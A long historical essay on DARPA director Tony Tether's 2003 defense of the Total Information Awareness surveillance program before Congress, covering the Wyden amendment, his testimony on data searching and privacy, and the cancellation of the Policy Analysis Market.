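# Tony Tether's Defense of Total Information Awareness Before Congress

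## Tether, the program and the dispute in Congress

Total Information Awareness (TIA) was a counterterrorism program of the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the part of the Defense Department that pays outside researchers to develop new military technology. It aimed to combine tools for finding signs of terrorist plots in data. DARPA's Information Awareness Office, headed by the retired admiral John Poindexter, ran TIA and related programs. Critics saw it as a plan for mass surveillance of Americans. In 2003 Tony Tether, DARPA's director, had to defend the work before Congress, and the office closed before the end of the year.

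### Tether at DARPA

Tether had moved between the Pentagon and its contractors for three decades. The chairman described Tether's career at the hearing of 6 May 2003, transcribed in the House Committee on Government Reform's *Can the Use of Factual Data Analysis Strengthen National Security?* (2003). Tether ran the National Intelligence Office, under the secretary of defense, from 1978. In 1982 he moved to DARPA to head its Strategic Technology Office. He left in 1986 and held senior posts at Ford Aerospace and the contractor SAIC. He became director of DARPA on 18 June 2001.

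Tether described the job in two interviews for a history of the agency, in May 2007 and February 2009, published together as DARPA's *Dr. Tony Tether*. Donald Rumsfeld, the defense secretary, had told him to make DARPA what it had been twenty years earlier. Tether took control of spending away from the heads of DARPA's offices, who he thought had been running separate fiefdoms. Within weeks of his arrival, Vice President Dick Cheney came for a briefing, with Rumsfeld in the room, and stayed five or six hours. Tether believed the visit "armor-proofed" the agency against the Pentagon's bureaucracy, but it did not protect him in Congress.

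### How TIA began

On 11 September 2001 Tether sent his staff home and stayed behind to answer the telephones. He recalled that, as he watched the towers burn, he knew the government would turn out to have had "all the data" but been unable to put it together. Official inquiries had reached much the same view by 2007, so hindsight may have influenced his memory. But the belief explains the program he chose, because if different agencies already held the warning signs, the government needed a way to combine them.

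By Tether's account, a man who had worked on this problem at DARPA called him about a program he had tried to start a couple of years before. Tether asked him to come back and run it. The caller declined and suggested Poindexter, who came in on a Saturday and argued that, with such a program, the government would have known of the attacks beforehand. Tether agreed and took Poindexter to the Pentagon to brief Tether's superior, Pete Aldridge, the under secretary for acquisition, technology and logistics, who told them to go ahead. Tether does not name the caller, who was probably Brian Sharkey. According to Government Executive's *Two controversial counter-terror programs share parallels* (2006), Poindexter called Sharkey, a friend and former colleague, on the morning of 12 September, and the two decided to press DARPA to back a full system.

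Tether's dates are less reliable than his story. He said that the program started within a week of the attacks. Government Executive puts Poindexter's pitch to him on 15 October, nearly five weeks after them, and that day was a Monday. An earlier profile, Government Executive's *Past haunts Pentagon data-mining technology guru* (2004), also has Poindexter bringing the idea to the Defense Department in October. The official chronology is slower still. In the Department of Defense's *Report to Congress regarding the Terrorism Information Awareness Program* (2003), DARPA creates the Information Awareness Office in January 2002, partly out of programs it already had, and TIA proper begins only in fiscal year 2003, which opened in October 2002. Perhaps the first telephone call came within a week. (The same interview has Tether joining DARPA on 18 June 2001 in one place and on 18 January in another.)

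The difference matters because Tether's version makes TIA look improvised in the first days of a war. DARPA had funded such research since 1996, as Tether acknowledged elsewhere in the interview, and then took some months to set up an office around it.

### Why Poindexter mattered

Poindexter had been President Ronald Reagan's national security adviser during the Iran-Contra affair, in which officials secretly sold arms to Iran and passed some of the proceeds to the Contras, rebels fighting the government of Nicaragua. Congress had cut off such aid. In an interview, WNYC Studios' *The Watchers*, Shane Harris, a journalist who wrote a book about Poindexter, said Poindexter reasoned that the ban applied to the intelligence agencies and did not mention the White House or its National Security Council. In 1990 a jury convicted Poindexter on five counts of deceiving Congress, and the judge sentenced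 him to six months in prison. The convictions were overturned for a reason unrelated to whether he had told the truth. The prosecution had made unfair use of testimony he gave Congress under immunity, as InternetNews' *Terrorist Futures Site Sinks Poindexter* recounts.

Poindexter, who was in charge of TIA, had once read a statutory limit as narrowly as he could, and a jury had found that he misled Congress about what followed. That history was a problem because TIA's defense would rest largely on assurances that its users would obey existing law. Tether saw the problem from the start. He said he took Poindexter to see Aldridge in person because there was "a sensitivity" about Poindexter more than about the program. Years later, Tether still could not tell how much of the opposition had been to TIA and how much to Poindexter.

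A smaller problem was the money Poindexter had earned at Syntek before returning to government. The company was then helping DARPA develop Project Genoa, a set of tools for intelligence analysts that later became part of TIA. The Center for Public Integrity (2002), an investigative newsroom, found from his disclosure forms that Syntek had paid him $147,182 a year, and reported that his new office would keep the firm as a contractor.

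### What TIA contained and what it cost

Besides the database searching that newspapers mostly covered, TIA included software for analysts in different agencies to work on a problem together, machine translation of foreign speech and text, and biometric identification of people by face or gait. The fullest independent account of the parts and their cost is *Total Information Awareness Programs*, a report that the Congressional Research Service, the research arm of Congress, updated in March 2003. It counts sixteen research efforts under Poindexter's office, including one meant to combine the others into a working prototype. The cost figures are the amounts DARPA requested for fiscal year 2003.

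| Purpose | $ million | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Data search and analysis | 53.0 | Genisys, for querying many databases as one; Evidence Extraction and Link Discovery; Human Identification at a Distance; monitoring for biological attack |
| Machine translation | 35.5 | Rapid summary and translation of foreign texts; speech-to-text; a phrase translator for troops |
| Tools for decision makers | 29.5 | Genoa and Genoa II, for collaboration; war games simulating terrorist groups |
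| Protection of defense information | 9.5 | Network security; detection of false information in open sources |
| Integration into a TIA system | 10.0 | The prototype itself |
| Total | 137.5 | |

The last two rows explain how the two sides could cite different but real figures for TIA's cost. Aldridge told reporters in November 2002, and again the following February, that TIA was a $10 million project, but that covered only integration. The components cost another $127.5 million that year, and the whole office cost $317 million over three years. Some of those programs had begun well before TIA and had other uses, so counting all their costs as TIA's overstates what the new idea cost. Yet Aldridge's figure was the more misleading of the two, since there was nothing to integrate without the components. The Congressional Research Service cites Tether as counting everything under the office as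 part of the TIA programs.

Data search was the largest single item in the table. It accounted for a little under two fifths of the money, or 28 percent if one excludes the research on recognizing faces and gaits.

### The alarm

Poindexter (2002), in *Overview of the Information Awareness Office*, openly described DARPA's new office and its programs at a conference in Anaheim, California, on 2 August 2002. Few people outside the field noticed until November, when the *New York Times* reported on TIA. *Total "Terrorism" Information Awareness (TIA)*, by the privacy group EPIC, summarized the fear that the system would give law enforcement access to private records without a warrant or any suspicion of wrongdoing.

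That month Senator Charles Grassley, a Republican, asked the Defense Department's inspector general for an audit. In December the Center for Public Integrity complained that Congress had held no hearings, although DARPA had been spending on such technology since the mid-1990s.

On 14 January 2003 the Center for Democracy and Technology (2003) and eight other organizations wrote to the leaders of the House Armed Services Committee. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Electronic Frontier Foundation signed alongside the American Conservative Union, Americans for Tax Reform and the Eagle Forum, groups on the right that seldom shared a cause with them. The organizations asked Congress to prohibit the development of TIA or, failing that, to suspend it and hold hearings. Some of the letter's wording was loose, describing what TIA "will collect", including telephone, bank and medical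 records, as if DARPA were about to switch on a finished system. The organizations' questions were better. They asked which databases TIA would reach, which privacy laws the government would have to change, whether the system worked, and what its errors would do to innocent people.

### The Wyden amendment

On 23 January the Senate adopted an amendment to a large spending bill from Ron Wyden, Democrat of Oregon, that turned several of those questions into a legal demand. In a Roll Call column, *Surveillance Program Tramples Rights* (2003), Wyden listed five Democratic co-sponsors and acknowledged help from Ted Stevens, the Alaska Republican who chaired the Appropriations Committee. Government Technology, a trade magazine, reported that the Senate voted unanimously "to end funding" until the government had adequate safeguards.

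The amendment did less than that. Its text, in the U.S. Senate's *Making Further Continuing Appropriations for Fiscal Year 2003* (2003), set a deadline and attached a penalty. Research money for TIA would stop 60 days after the bill became law unless the defense secretary, the attorney general and the director of central intelligence had by then sent Congress a joint report. The three officials had to:

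- explain how they were spending and meant to spend the money on each project, with a research schedule and target dates for deployment;
- assess how well such a system was likely to predict what terrorists would do;
- assess its likely effect on privacy and civil liberties;
- list the laws governing the information TIA would collect, and any changes to them that its use would require;
- pass on recommendations, endorsed by the attorney general, for limiting the harm to privacy.

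The president could continue the funding without a report, but only by certifying in writing that the deadline was impracticable and that stopping the research would endanger national security.

A second provision had no expiry date and probably mattered more to DARPA, because the agency hands its inventions to others. No agency could deploy any part of TIA, or transfer it to another agency, until the defense secretary had described the plan to Congress and Congress had passed a specific authorization and a specific appropriation. The Senate exempted lawful military operations abroad, and lawful foreign intelligence work conducted wholly overseas or wholly against people who were not "United States persons", a legal category that includes citizens and permanent residents. It also defined TIA to include related and successor programs, so renaming the program would not remove the restrictions.

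Both houses approved the spending bill on 13 February with slight changes to Wyden's language, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Privacy*. One change gave the three officials 90 days to report instead of 60, which moved their deadline to 20 May 2003. Research continued in the meantime, and by March DARPA had committed $7.4 million of the year's $10 million for integration.

### The two boards

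On 7 February, between the Senate's vote and final passage, the Department of Defense had tried to pre-empt Congress by announcing two oversight boards in its *Total Information Awareness (TIA) Update* (2003). Aldridge, who had approved the program, would chair an internal board of senior officials that would set rules for using TIA's tools within the department and for passing them to other agencies. The other members, named in a separate article (Department of Defense, 2003), included the department's general counsel and its heads of legislative affairs and public affairs. Newton Minow, a law professor at Northwestern University, would chair an outside committee whose members included Floyd Abrams, a well-known civil rights attorney, and Griffin Bell, a former attorney general.

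Aldridge acknowledged that this changed little. "There has been no reduction in the scope of TIA," he said, as quoted in Route Fifty's *Data mining project gets two oversight panels* (2003). The reporter interpreted the internal board as an attempt to avert calls for congressional oversight. The ACLU (2003) responded the same day that the outside group was welcome and overdue, but no substitute for action by Congress. Congress still passed the amendment six days later.

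Tether later made the outside committee sound more powerful than it was. At the May hearing, he compared it to the boards that approve experiments on animals or human subjects, where researchers could get "someone to say yes or no". But under the department's announcement, the committee would advise the secretary of defense on law and policy and would have no power to refuse anything.

### A slow reply

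Tether conceded one error in those months. "We were so stunned by the outrageous comments that we didn't do anything", he told the House Committee on Government Reform in May, adding that this went on "for some time". The press reports had worried him enough that he called his staff to ask whether they were doing what he thought they were doing. The admission fits DARPA better than the Pentagon, since Aldridge was answering reporters' questions by 20 November. But Aldridge answered with the $10 million figure, and the boards came almost three months after the first reports, after the coalition had written its letter and the Senate had voted.

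The department spent the spring preparing its case. In March Paul McHale, the assistant secretary of defense for homeland security, testified that the military did not expect to use TIA itself and would hand it to civilian law enforcement, which did not give critics the reassurance they wanted. On 7 April Poindexter drafted directives requiring everyone who supported TIA's test sites to take yearly training in the rules on intelligence about Americans. The report to Congress was still in clearance when a House subcommittee on technology and information policy, chaired by Adam Putnam, a Florida Republican, called three agencies to explain their plans for searching data. The FBI and the Transportation Security Administration each sent a senior official. Tether testified for DARPA on 6 May, two weeks before the report was due.

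## What Tether told Congress in May 2003

Tether was the last of three witnesses on 6 May. Only three members attended: Putnam, Michigan Republican Candice Miller, and William Lacy Clay of Missouri, the subcommittee's senior Democrat. Tether told them he would discuss "just a very small part" of TIA, the searching of data, and would leave the rest to the report due on 20 May. His main claims, in his testimony and a longer written statement, were that DARPA only built tools, that TIA was not data mining, that it would rely on data the government already held, and that privacy protection was part of the research.

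### DARPA as toolmaker

In his written statement, Tether (2003) described DARPA as "essentially, tool makers". He said that DARPA would not use the results itself, and that other agencies, or Congress, would decide whether and how to use them. At the hearing he added that DARPA collected no data. When Clay asked how he would check the accuracy of private companies' records, Tether answered that accuracy was "really on their nickel", referring to the agencies that would run the searches.

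Clay then turned to the Privacy Act, which gives people the right to see and correct the records that federal agencies hold about them. He understood Tether to want a system that followed the spirit of the act and not its letter. "That is correct," Tether said, according to the House Committee on Government Reform's transcript. His answer was odd because his written statement promised that agencies would use the tools only in ways that complied with the act. Clay objected that DARPA could not let people see and correct data held by private companies, so a promise to comply seemed "misleading". Tether repeated that DARPA did not collect data, and described technology that would let agencies share records without exposing their sources, which would protect the agencies rather than the citizens Clay had asked about.

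Putnam later asked whether people harmed by wrong information would have any redress. Admiral James Loy, head of the Transportation Security Administration, said his agency would appoint an advocate for passengers. Tether said "Same here" and described software to track who used the data. That software might catch a snooping analyst, but it would not help someone whose record was wrong.

The claim that DARPA only built tools was also not entirely accurate. Tether told the subcommittee that DARPA had "experimental nodes" at the Army's Intelligence and Security Command and at the Special Operations, Strategic and Joint Forces commands. Two weeks later the Department of Defense listed nine participating organizations, including the CIA and the National Security Agency. Analysts at these organizations were already applying the tools to real problems, such as finding connections in data from detainees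 from Afghanistan. Another of Poindexter's draft directives of 7 April barred DARPA's staff and contractors from collecting data, but it had them analyze real data during experiments and left the intelligence agencies to judge the results.

Tether was right that DARPA did not collect the data, but parts of TIA were already in use for intelligence work. The department stated that the search tools at these sites ran only on foreign intelligence that the agencies lawfully held. Even that intelligence could include information about Americans. In a paper attached to the report, the Army acknowledged that a system collecting hundreds of millions of events a day inadvertently took in some.

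Near the end of the hearing, Tether said privacy advocates knew that DARPA was not the problem. They distrusted the people who would use the tools, he said, and if they could stop anyone from building the tools, "they don't have to worry about the other people". He meant this as a complaint, but it fairly states his critics' case. Stanley (2003), who worked on technology for the ACLU, told the Pentagon's outside advisory committee in June that DARPA could not say how other agencies would use TIA. He said the committee should therefore ask what the system would be capable of doing, and whether an agency could connect it to as many databases as it liked. Steve McCraw, the FBI's witness on 6 May, had already shown why this mattered. When asked about using such technology against ordinary crime, he said the bureau "would love to leverage that" wherever the law allowed.

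The Wyden amendment dealt with this problem by letting research continue while restricting the handover to other agencies. A week after the hearing, Wyden (2003) warned the Senate in *Intelligence Authorization* that he would object to taking up any bill that undid or modified the amendment.

### Two kinds of search

Tether defined data mining as the use of statistics to search large amounts of data for useful, previously unknown patterns. Companies do this to predict purchases or find fraud. He thought it a poor way to find terrorists, for much the same reasons as the critics. Plots are so rare and so varied that software looking for anything "suspicious" would produce unmanageable numbers of false positives (innocent people or activities flagged by a search). Data mining would also typically require moving all the data to one place.

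Tether said DARPA's method began with an imagined attack. Experts would use past attacks, intelligence and war games to work out what the attackers would have to do and which of those steps would leave traces in records. Analysts would then use the resulting model, in effect a list of questions, to search for matching records, leaving each database where it was. Tether compared this to software that searches an aerial image for the known shape of a target, so that an analyst does not have to inspect every pixel.

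In his written statement, Tether divided data searches into two kinds. A subject-based search starts from a known suspect and follows links to other people, places and events. A pattern-based search starts without a suspect and looks for anyone whose records match a pattern written down in advance. Tether expected analysts to combine the two.

Tether's main example was a truck bomb. An analyst might ask whether any foreign visitors were staying in cities, buying a lot of fertilizer and renting trucks. If 17 people fit that description, the analyst would learn the number but not who they were. Learning more might require authorization based on an independent review of the evidence, "by a court, for example".

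Tether argued that both kinds of search were "investigative as opposed to broad surveillance", because both began with something known. But a subject-based search requires some reason to suspect a particular person, while a pattern-based search requires only that somebody has imagined an attack. Stanley gave the example of a model that included people who had recently bought several garden hoses. The system would have to check everyone in the database for those purchases, so the government would in effect be secretly questioning each person. The computer must search everyone's records to find the 17 people Tether's analyst sees.

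Tether's denial that this was data mining also depended on a narrow definition. Earlier that afternoon McCraw had defined data mining to include extracting information by "defined criteria", which would cover a pattern-based search, and Tether himself referred to "the data mining part" of TIA. Even under his narrow definition, the denial did not hold for all the research. One of the office's programs, Evidence Extraction and Link Discovery, had $16.6 million that year. The Department of Defense wrote that the program's goal was to "extend data-mining technology", and that one component would "suggest previously unknown but potentially significant patterns". That is very close to what Tether said DARPA was not doing. The department maintained that this was not data mining in the commercial sense, since the work started from intelligence reports and looked for rare connections instead of common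 ones. DARPA does seem to have worked mainly from imagined attacks, but Tether's denial was too broad.

Tether was also inconsistent about how hard it would be to search the data. He told Miller that searching was "really the easy part" and that the hard part was getting agencies to work together and building the models. But in his written statement, he had admitted that DARPA did "not know how to do it right now" when the pattern was scattered across many databases.

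### Searching in stages

Tether accepted that many of the first matches would be false, but he objected to what he called a caricature, in which officials press a "print" button and arrest warrants come out. He pointed out that guards do not arrest everyone who sets off a metal detector. Nor does a navy attack on the first sign of a submarine; it uses different, independent sensors to move from a "possible" submarine to a "probable" and then a certain one. TIA's analysts would likewise look for fresh evidence at each stage.

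Tether gave no error rates, so the figures below are illustrative. Suppose a database covers 200 million innocent people and the first search wrongly flags 1% of them. In the middle column, two further checks are independent, and each wrongly flags 1% of the innocent people who reach it. In the last column, the later checks each wrongly flag 10%.

| Stage | Innocent people still flagged, independent checks | Innocent people still flagged, overlapping checks |
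|---|---|---|
| First search | 2,000,000 | 2,000,000 |
| Second check | 20,000 | 200,000 |
| Third check | 200 | 20,000 |

The middle column supports Tether, since investigators could look into 200 people. But it holds only if an innocent person flagged by one check is no more likely to be flagged by the next, and records about the same person are often related. Landscapers who buy fertilizer are also more likely than most people to rent trucks. If two databases both draw on a record that confuses someone with a suspect of the same name, the second will repeat the mistake and appear to confirm it. With overlapping checks, a hundred times as many innocent people remain. Either way, the second stage means investigating two million innocent people further. If every check flagged ten real plotters in the middle column's case, more than 95% of the people left would still be innocent.

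DARPA had at least begun to test the idea. According to the Department of Defense, DARPA was simulating about 10 million people whose telephone calls, travel and purchases would produce billions of transactions. Teams playing terrorists would plan attacks and add the transactions needed to carry them out. Researchers would then try to find those transactions among innocent activity, some of it made to look suspicious. If the software could not find the attacks even in simulated data, the department wrote, "there is no reason to proceed". The test was sensible, and it used no real people's records. But on 20 May DARPA had no results to report, so Congress could not yet tell whether Tether's stages would reduce the errors to a manageable number.

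### Data the government already held

Clay first asked about transaction data, the records of purchases, rentals and travel that private companies hold. Tether blamed the press and replied, "I don't think we ever really said that TIA will use transaction information" of that kind. He said the emphasis was on data that intelligence agencies already collected legally, which he personally believed contained everything needed to detect an attack. But he added that researchers were looking at whether other data would speed up detection, and that transportation records seemed useful because terrorists had to use commercial airlines, trains and rental vehicles.

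Putnam, who said he was trying to help with DARPA's "PR problem", invited Tether to state on the record that the agency did not contemplate monitoring credit card transactions, library loans or video rentals. Tether would not go quite that far. "Contemplating is the word I am having trouble with," he said, because DARPA paid many researchers to think about what data might be useful. He said he would be "extraordinarily surprised" if that data included video rentals. Putnam asked instead whether there were plans to deploy such monitoring, and Tether said there were none. Tether also said he would probably regret his remark about transportation data.

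Tether's testimony was more candid than the next day's news suggested. *Pentagon Surveillance Plan Is Described as Less Invasive* (Clymer, 2003), in the *New York Times*, reported that Tether had told Congress the program would not look into Americans' financial or health records, but he had not promised anything that firm.

Tether's own example shows why he could not. Government files might identify foreign visitors, but shops and rental companies hold most of the records of who has bought fertilizer or rented a truck. His concession on transportation would cover the truck rentals but not the fertilizer purchases, and without the fertilizer purchases the search would find any visitor to a city who had rented a truck.

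Tether was also wrong about what DARPA had said. Stanley quoted Poindexter telling the August 2002 conference that "the transaction space" was a significant new source that "needs to be mined". He also reproduced a DARPA chart from before the controversy that listed many categories of data, much of it privately held. But Stanley overstated Tether's answer when he presented it as a denial that DARPA planned to use such data. Tether denied only that DARPA had said so, then described research into the question.

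The 20 May report clears up much of the confusion. The Department of Defense explained that work at the test sites rested on the premise that the government already had the data it needed and had to work together better. In the laboratory, DARPA was testing whether adding transaction data "not already in government databases" would be "highly beneficial". The department's examples included airline tickets, payments for specialized training and materials for a bomb. It even considered the privacy problems that would arise if TIA required government software on privately owned databases. Tether had described the test sites accurately, but he made the laboratory work sound like a university researcher's speculation, when it was one of the program's stated aims.

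The department also offered written assurances that TIA would not give the government new legal access to data, compile dossiers on citizens, or build one great database. According to the Associated Press' *Pentagon makes promises on new surveillance system* (2003), neither Wyden nor a coalition of privacy groups was satisfied. In the ACLU's *Pentagon Releases Report on Cyber-Surveillance System's Privacy Threat* (2003), Barry Steinhardt, head of its technology program, called the way the department was selling TIA "Orwellian".

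Wyden wrote to Tether on 24 June about the promise not to create or use a central database. TIA would still "access any number of such databases and then sort through the information", he wrote in the letter, which is quoted in the Office of Senator Ron Wyden's *Wyden Questions Defense Department in Response to “Total Information” Report* (2003). Wyden was right that the promise resolved little, because DARPA wanted analysts to be able to query separate databases as if they were one. Leaving the data in place has some value, since the government never acquires a complete copy to misuse, but it does not limit what an analyst can find out.

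The letter made more than ten points, according to Nextgov's *Wyden presses TIA probe* (2003). Wyden asked what types of data DARPA would obtain for testing, how it would get and protect the data, and whether it would notify Congress. He also asked whether a planned face-recognition database of more than a million people would include US citizens, and whether those citizens would have a choice about being included. Tether does not appear to have replied publicly.

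### Privacy protection as research

Tether wrote that DARPA had looked from the start for ways to build privacy into the technology, because the public would not otherwise accept it and because agencies would not share intelligence if doing so exposed their sources.

One method was selective revelation, which the truck-bomb example illustrates. The analyst's credentials would be attached to each query, and the amount of information returned would depend on who was asking, how far the investigation had gone and what the analyst had permission to see. Another method was an audit record of who had retrieved what. DARPA was considering encrypting these records, and perhaps sending copies to outsiders so that nobody inside an agency could alter them. It was also looking at marking each copy of the data so that investigators could trace a leak, and at letting a trusted third party control the searches.

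Little of this privacy technology existed in May 2003. The program developing it, Genisys Privacy Protection, had begun only that fiscal year, with $3.9 million, or about 3 percent of the office's budget. The Department of Defense expected the first privacy algorithms by September 2003, a "trusted guard" for personal data a year later, and automated auditing in 2006. DARPA was still studying whether it could build a "privacy appliance", a tamper-resistant device that would sit on top of a database, enforce access rules and record any abuse. Yet the schedule called for a first TIA prototype by the end of 2002, so the search tools reached analysts well before the new protections. That mattered less while the tools ran on foreign intelligence under existing rules, and the department acknowledged that TIA's suitability for wider use would "depend heavily" on whether the protections worked.

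Working protections would not have satisfied everyone. Stanley asked the advisory committee to imagine a government computer that transcribed every telephone call in the country and alerted the authorities only when a conversation matched a threat scenario. No official would hear the innocent calls, but people would still feel watched and speak less freely. The comparison is a little unfair to TIA, because a list of purchases usually reveals less than a private conversation, and companies already keep such lists. But it shows that hiding names from analysts addresses only part of the objection.

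Tether mentioned a court only as an example of who might give permission to reveal the names, and the department recommended no changes to the law. Software could enforce a requirement for a judge's approval only if somebody first made that requirement. Paul Rosenzweig of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute, testified at the subcommittee's follow-up hearing on 20 May. He did not think the risk of abuse was a reason to abandon such systems, but he told the House Committee on Government Reform that Congress would need "absolute, unfettered access" to information about how they operated, and that somebody would have to be able to examine individual cases. The audit records Tether described could have made that possible, although he did not say who would be entitled to read them.

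## The Policy Analysis Market and the closure of the office

In July 2003 the dispute moved from databases to the Policy Analysis Market, a small forecasting project in the same office. It was a planned website where people would trade forecasts about the Middle East for real money. DARPA paid for it through FutureMAP (Futures Markets Applied to Prediction), its research program on markets as forecasting tools.

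Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University who helped design the market, writes in *The Policy Analysis Market (and FutureMAP) Archive* that the idea began in 2000, when Michael Foster, an official at the National Science Foundation, persuaded DARPA to fund research on such markets. DARPA asked for proposals in May 2001, before Tether arrived. Poindexter did not originate the idea, but DARPA placed the program in his office in 2002. The company Net Exchange built the market, and the Economist Intelligence Unit, which belongs to the publisher of *The Economist*, was to judge afterwards what had happened in each country.

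### How the market was meant to work

Net Exchange planned about a hundred basic markets. For each of eight countries, traders would forecast political instability, military activity, economic growth and American involvement, quarter by quarter. Other contracts would cover world trade, the American economy, US military casualties and Western casualties of terrorism, along with a few miscellaneous events the team had not yet chosen.

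In the simplest kind of market, a contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it does not. Suppose a contract on US troops leaving Saudi Arabia costs 40 cents. A trader who thinks the chance is 50 percent expects to gain ten cents by buying, which pushes the price up, while one who thinks it is 30 percent sells, which pushes the price down. If the price settles at 40 cents, the traders' combined estimate is roughly 40 percent.

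The designers cared most about combinations. If a contract that pays only when the troops leave *and* Saudi Arabia becomes unstable costs 10 cents, traders put the chance of instability, given a withdrawal, at 10/40, or 25 percent. If other prices imply a 15 percent chance should the troops stay, an official has a forecast of what the policy might do. (Only might, because traders could also expect the troops to leave when trouble was already coming.)

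Getting people to trade combinations was hard. In an early simulation, a dozen students trading for real money made only about a dozen trades over a few days, which Hanson calls a serious failure. The team then tried an automated market maker, software that always offers a price. It was more accurate than the alternatives in laboratory experiments where six traders set 255 prices in five minutes.

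The next step was a small trial. Registration would open on 1 August, and on 1 September a hundred testers would start trading with $100 each from the project. Public trading would follow in January 2004. The team had budgeted only $50,000 to subsidize the market maker, so individual bets could not exceed a few tens of dollars. The website described a larger plan, with trading from 1 October and as many as 10,000 traders by January.

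### 28 and 29 July 2003

Wyden and Byron Dorgan, a North Dakota Democrat, made the plan public on Monday, 28 July. Mark (2003), in *Pentagon Folds Hand in Online Terrorism Futures Scheme*, puts their press conference late in the day. But Dorgan, who was there, told the Senate that day that it had taken place "this morning" (Dorgan, 2003, *DARPA and the Futures Market*).

The senators showed reporters an image from the website. Its sample contracts included the assassination of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat, the overthrow of the king of Jordan and a North Korean missile attack. Wyden called the project "a federal betting parlor on atrocities and terrorism", according to the transcript, *Senators Ron Wyden and Byron Dorgan Hold News Conference* (2003). DARPA had spent about $600,000 on the market and wanted $8 million for FutureMAP over the next two years. The senators said they would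 try to stop the market through the spending bill if DARPA did not.

In Federal Document Clearing House's *U.S. Senator Ron Wyden Holds News Conference Following Closed Policy Luncheon* (2003), Dorgan says the Defense Department took the image off the website a couple of hours later. DARPA still defended the research that Monday. The Associated Press' *Pentagon Abandons Terrorism Betting Plan* quotes DARPA's statement that markets could reveal "dispersed and even hidden information" and often did better than experts.

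On Tuesday the Senate Foreign Relations Committee opened a hearing on Iraq at 9:33 a.m., according to the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 108-255*. Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy secretary of defense, was a witness. Meanwhile John Warner, the Virginia Republican who chaired the Armed Services Committee, consulted two other Republican chairmen, Pat Roberts of the Intelligence Committee and Ted Stevens of Appropriations. They agreed that the market had to be stopped. Warner telephoned Tether, then told a hearing of his own committee that he and Tether had "mutually agreed that this thing should be stopped", as CNN's *Pentagon folds bets on terror* (2003) reported. Dow Jones published the news at 11:26 a.m. Eastern time.

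Reuters followed at 12:19 p.m. with Wolfowitz's answer to the senators. He said he had learned of the program from a newspaper on his way to the hearing. "I share your shock at this kind of program," he said, adding that it was "being terminated". He also defended DARPA as "brilliantly imaginative", though perhaps too imaginative in this case. Dawn's *Pentagon scraps betting on terror attacks* quotes him more tentatively: "My understanding is it's going to be terminated". The wire times, listed in *Press Coverage of the Policy Analysis Market*, are times of publication, so Wolfowitz may have spoken before Warner did. Either way, he seems to be relaying someone else's decision.

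In DARPA's *FutureMAP Program Canceled* (2003), Tether withdrew the agency from all of FutureMAP and ended the related small-business research immediately. The notice is dated but gives no time. DARPA probably released it that afternoon, because a CNN story timed at 3:25 p.m. still quoted an older DARPA statement.

### Who canceled it

By Wednesday evening Rumsfeld was taking responsibility for the cancellation. "I canceled it," he said in a clip that Fox News' *Economic Professor Eric Zitzewitz Thinks Internet Futures Market in Possible Terrorist Incidents* used the next day. He doubted that the idea was brilliant, but said that even if it had been, it could not have worked in the environment in which it was introduced.

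These accounts conflict, and no report from 29 July shows Rumsfeld giving an order. Most likely Warner, backed by the chairman of the committee that controlled DARPA's money, left Tether little choice, and Tether agreed on the telephone. Rumsfeld may have approved the result or separately ordered the same thing. Tether issued the notice, but the decision was hardly his. He could not claim ignorance, as Wolfowitz had, because Warner said that Tether and Poindexter had both personally reviewed the program.

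### Tether's reasons

In the notice, Tether put his reasons as questions, asking whether adversaries could manipulate the market and whether people would keep trading once the authorities used it to prevent attacks.

Both problems were real. A group planning an attack could sell contracts to make it look unlikely, or buy contracts on some other attack to send the authorities to the wrong place. Participation was a problem because traders could lose money when their warnings were useful. Someone who bought at 5 cents, rightly believing that a plot was under way, would lose the money if the police noticed the rising price and stopped the plot. The trader could avoid the loss by selling at 50 cents, but the next buyer would take it instead, and eventually people would stop buying.

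But DARPA already knew about both problems. The older statement that CNN quoted listed the same two questions, word for word, as the chief "technical challenges and uncertainties" facing the research. The program's web page, DARPA's *FutureMap*, required markets "sufficiently robust to withstand manipulation" and attractive enough to keep participants. In December 2002, according to a contract notice in SAM Daily (2002), DARPA was planning "red team exercises", in which people play the adversary, and studies of incentives for participation. Hanson's team had run laboratory experiments on manipulation from the start.

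Tether now treated questions that DARPA had been paying researchers to answer as reasons not to do the research. He cited no new finding. His explanation was less candid than Rumsfeld's, saying only that he had reconsidered the challenges "in light of the recent concerns surrounding the program", meaning the senators' concerns.

This weakens Tether's May defense of TIA, that DARPA should be free to find out whether a technology worked before anyone decided whether to use it. A trial with a hundred people and $10,000 in stakes was a cheap way to find out. Tether could, however, have pointed to a difference between the two projects. DARPA could test its search software on simulated people without affecting anyone, but a market needs real traders, and an American government project quoting odds on the fall of an allied king might cause trouble in Jordan even if it was called research. That would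 have been a better reason than either of the ones he gave.

Wyden suspected that the launch would also have broken his amendment's ban on deploying any part of TIA without Congress's approval. Roll Call's *One Defense Program Down, One to Go for Dorgan and Wyden* (2003) reported his view that it certainly broke the spirit of the law. He was less sure that it broke the letter, because a private contractor would be running the market, and the cancellation made the question moot.

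### Hanson's complaint and the senators' objection

Hanson complains that between the press conference and the cancellation, no one from Congress asked his team whether the accusations were correct, or whether it could cut the most offensive parts. He says the senators were wrong to claim that people could bet on individual terrorist attacks. He explains that the examples were colorful extras that Net Exchange's president, Charles Polk, had put in the faint background of a sample screen.

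The senators' words support part of this. Wyden said they were relying "on the Web site alone", and both men told reporters several times that they did not know the details. They also made one mistake in DARPA's favor, insisting that the government would not be paying the winners, when the project would have subsidized trading. Wyden's fear that the market would help fund Al Qaeda does not fit the limits planned for the trial. At the five-cent price he used as an example, a $30 bet could have made at most $570. On the related fear that terrorists would bet on their own attacks, Polk told MSNBC (2003) that such bets would have created the kind of warning signal the market was designed to highlight.

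DARPA shared the fault with Congress. Wyden said he had written to ask for more details, including on this program, and never got a reply. Hanson's claim that DARPA "said nothing" that day is wrong, since it issued the statement on Monday. The senators also had not wildly misread the project. Hanson himself says that DARPA's report to Congress in May described FutureMAP in terms of predicting a biological attack on Israel, and Tether's notice gave its purpose as using markets "to predict and thereby prevent terrorist attacks". Dorgan's charge that people could bet on the deaths of American soldiers was fair too, because the planned contracts included US military casualties.

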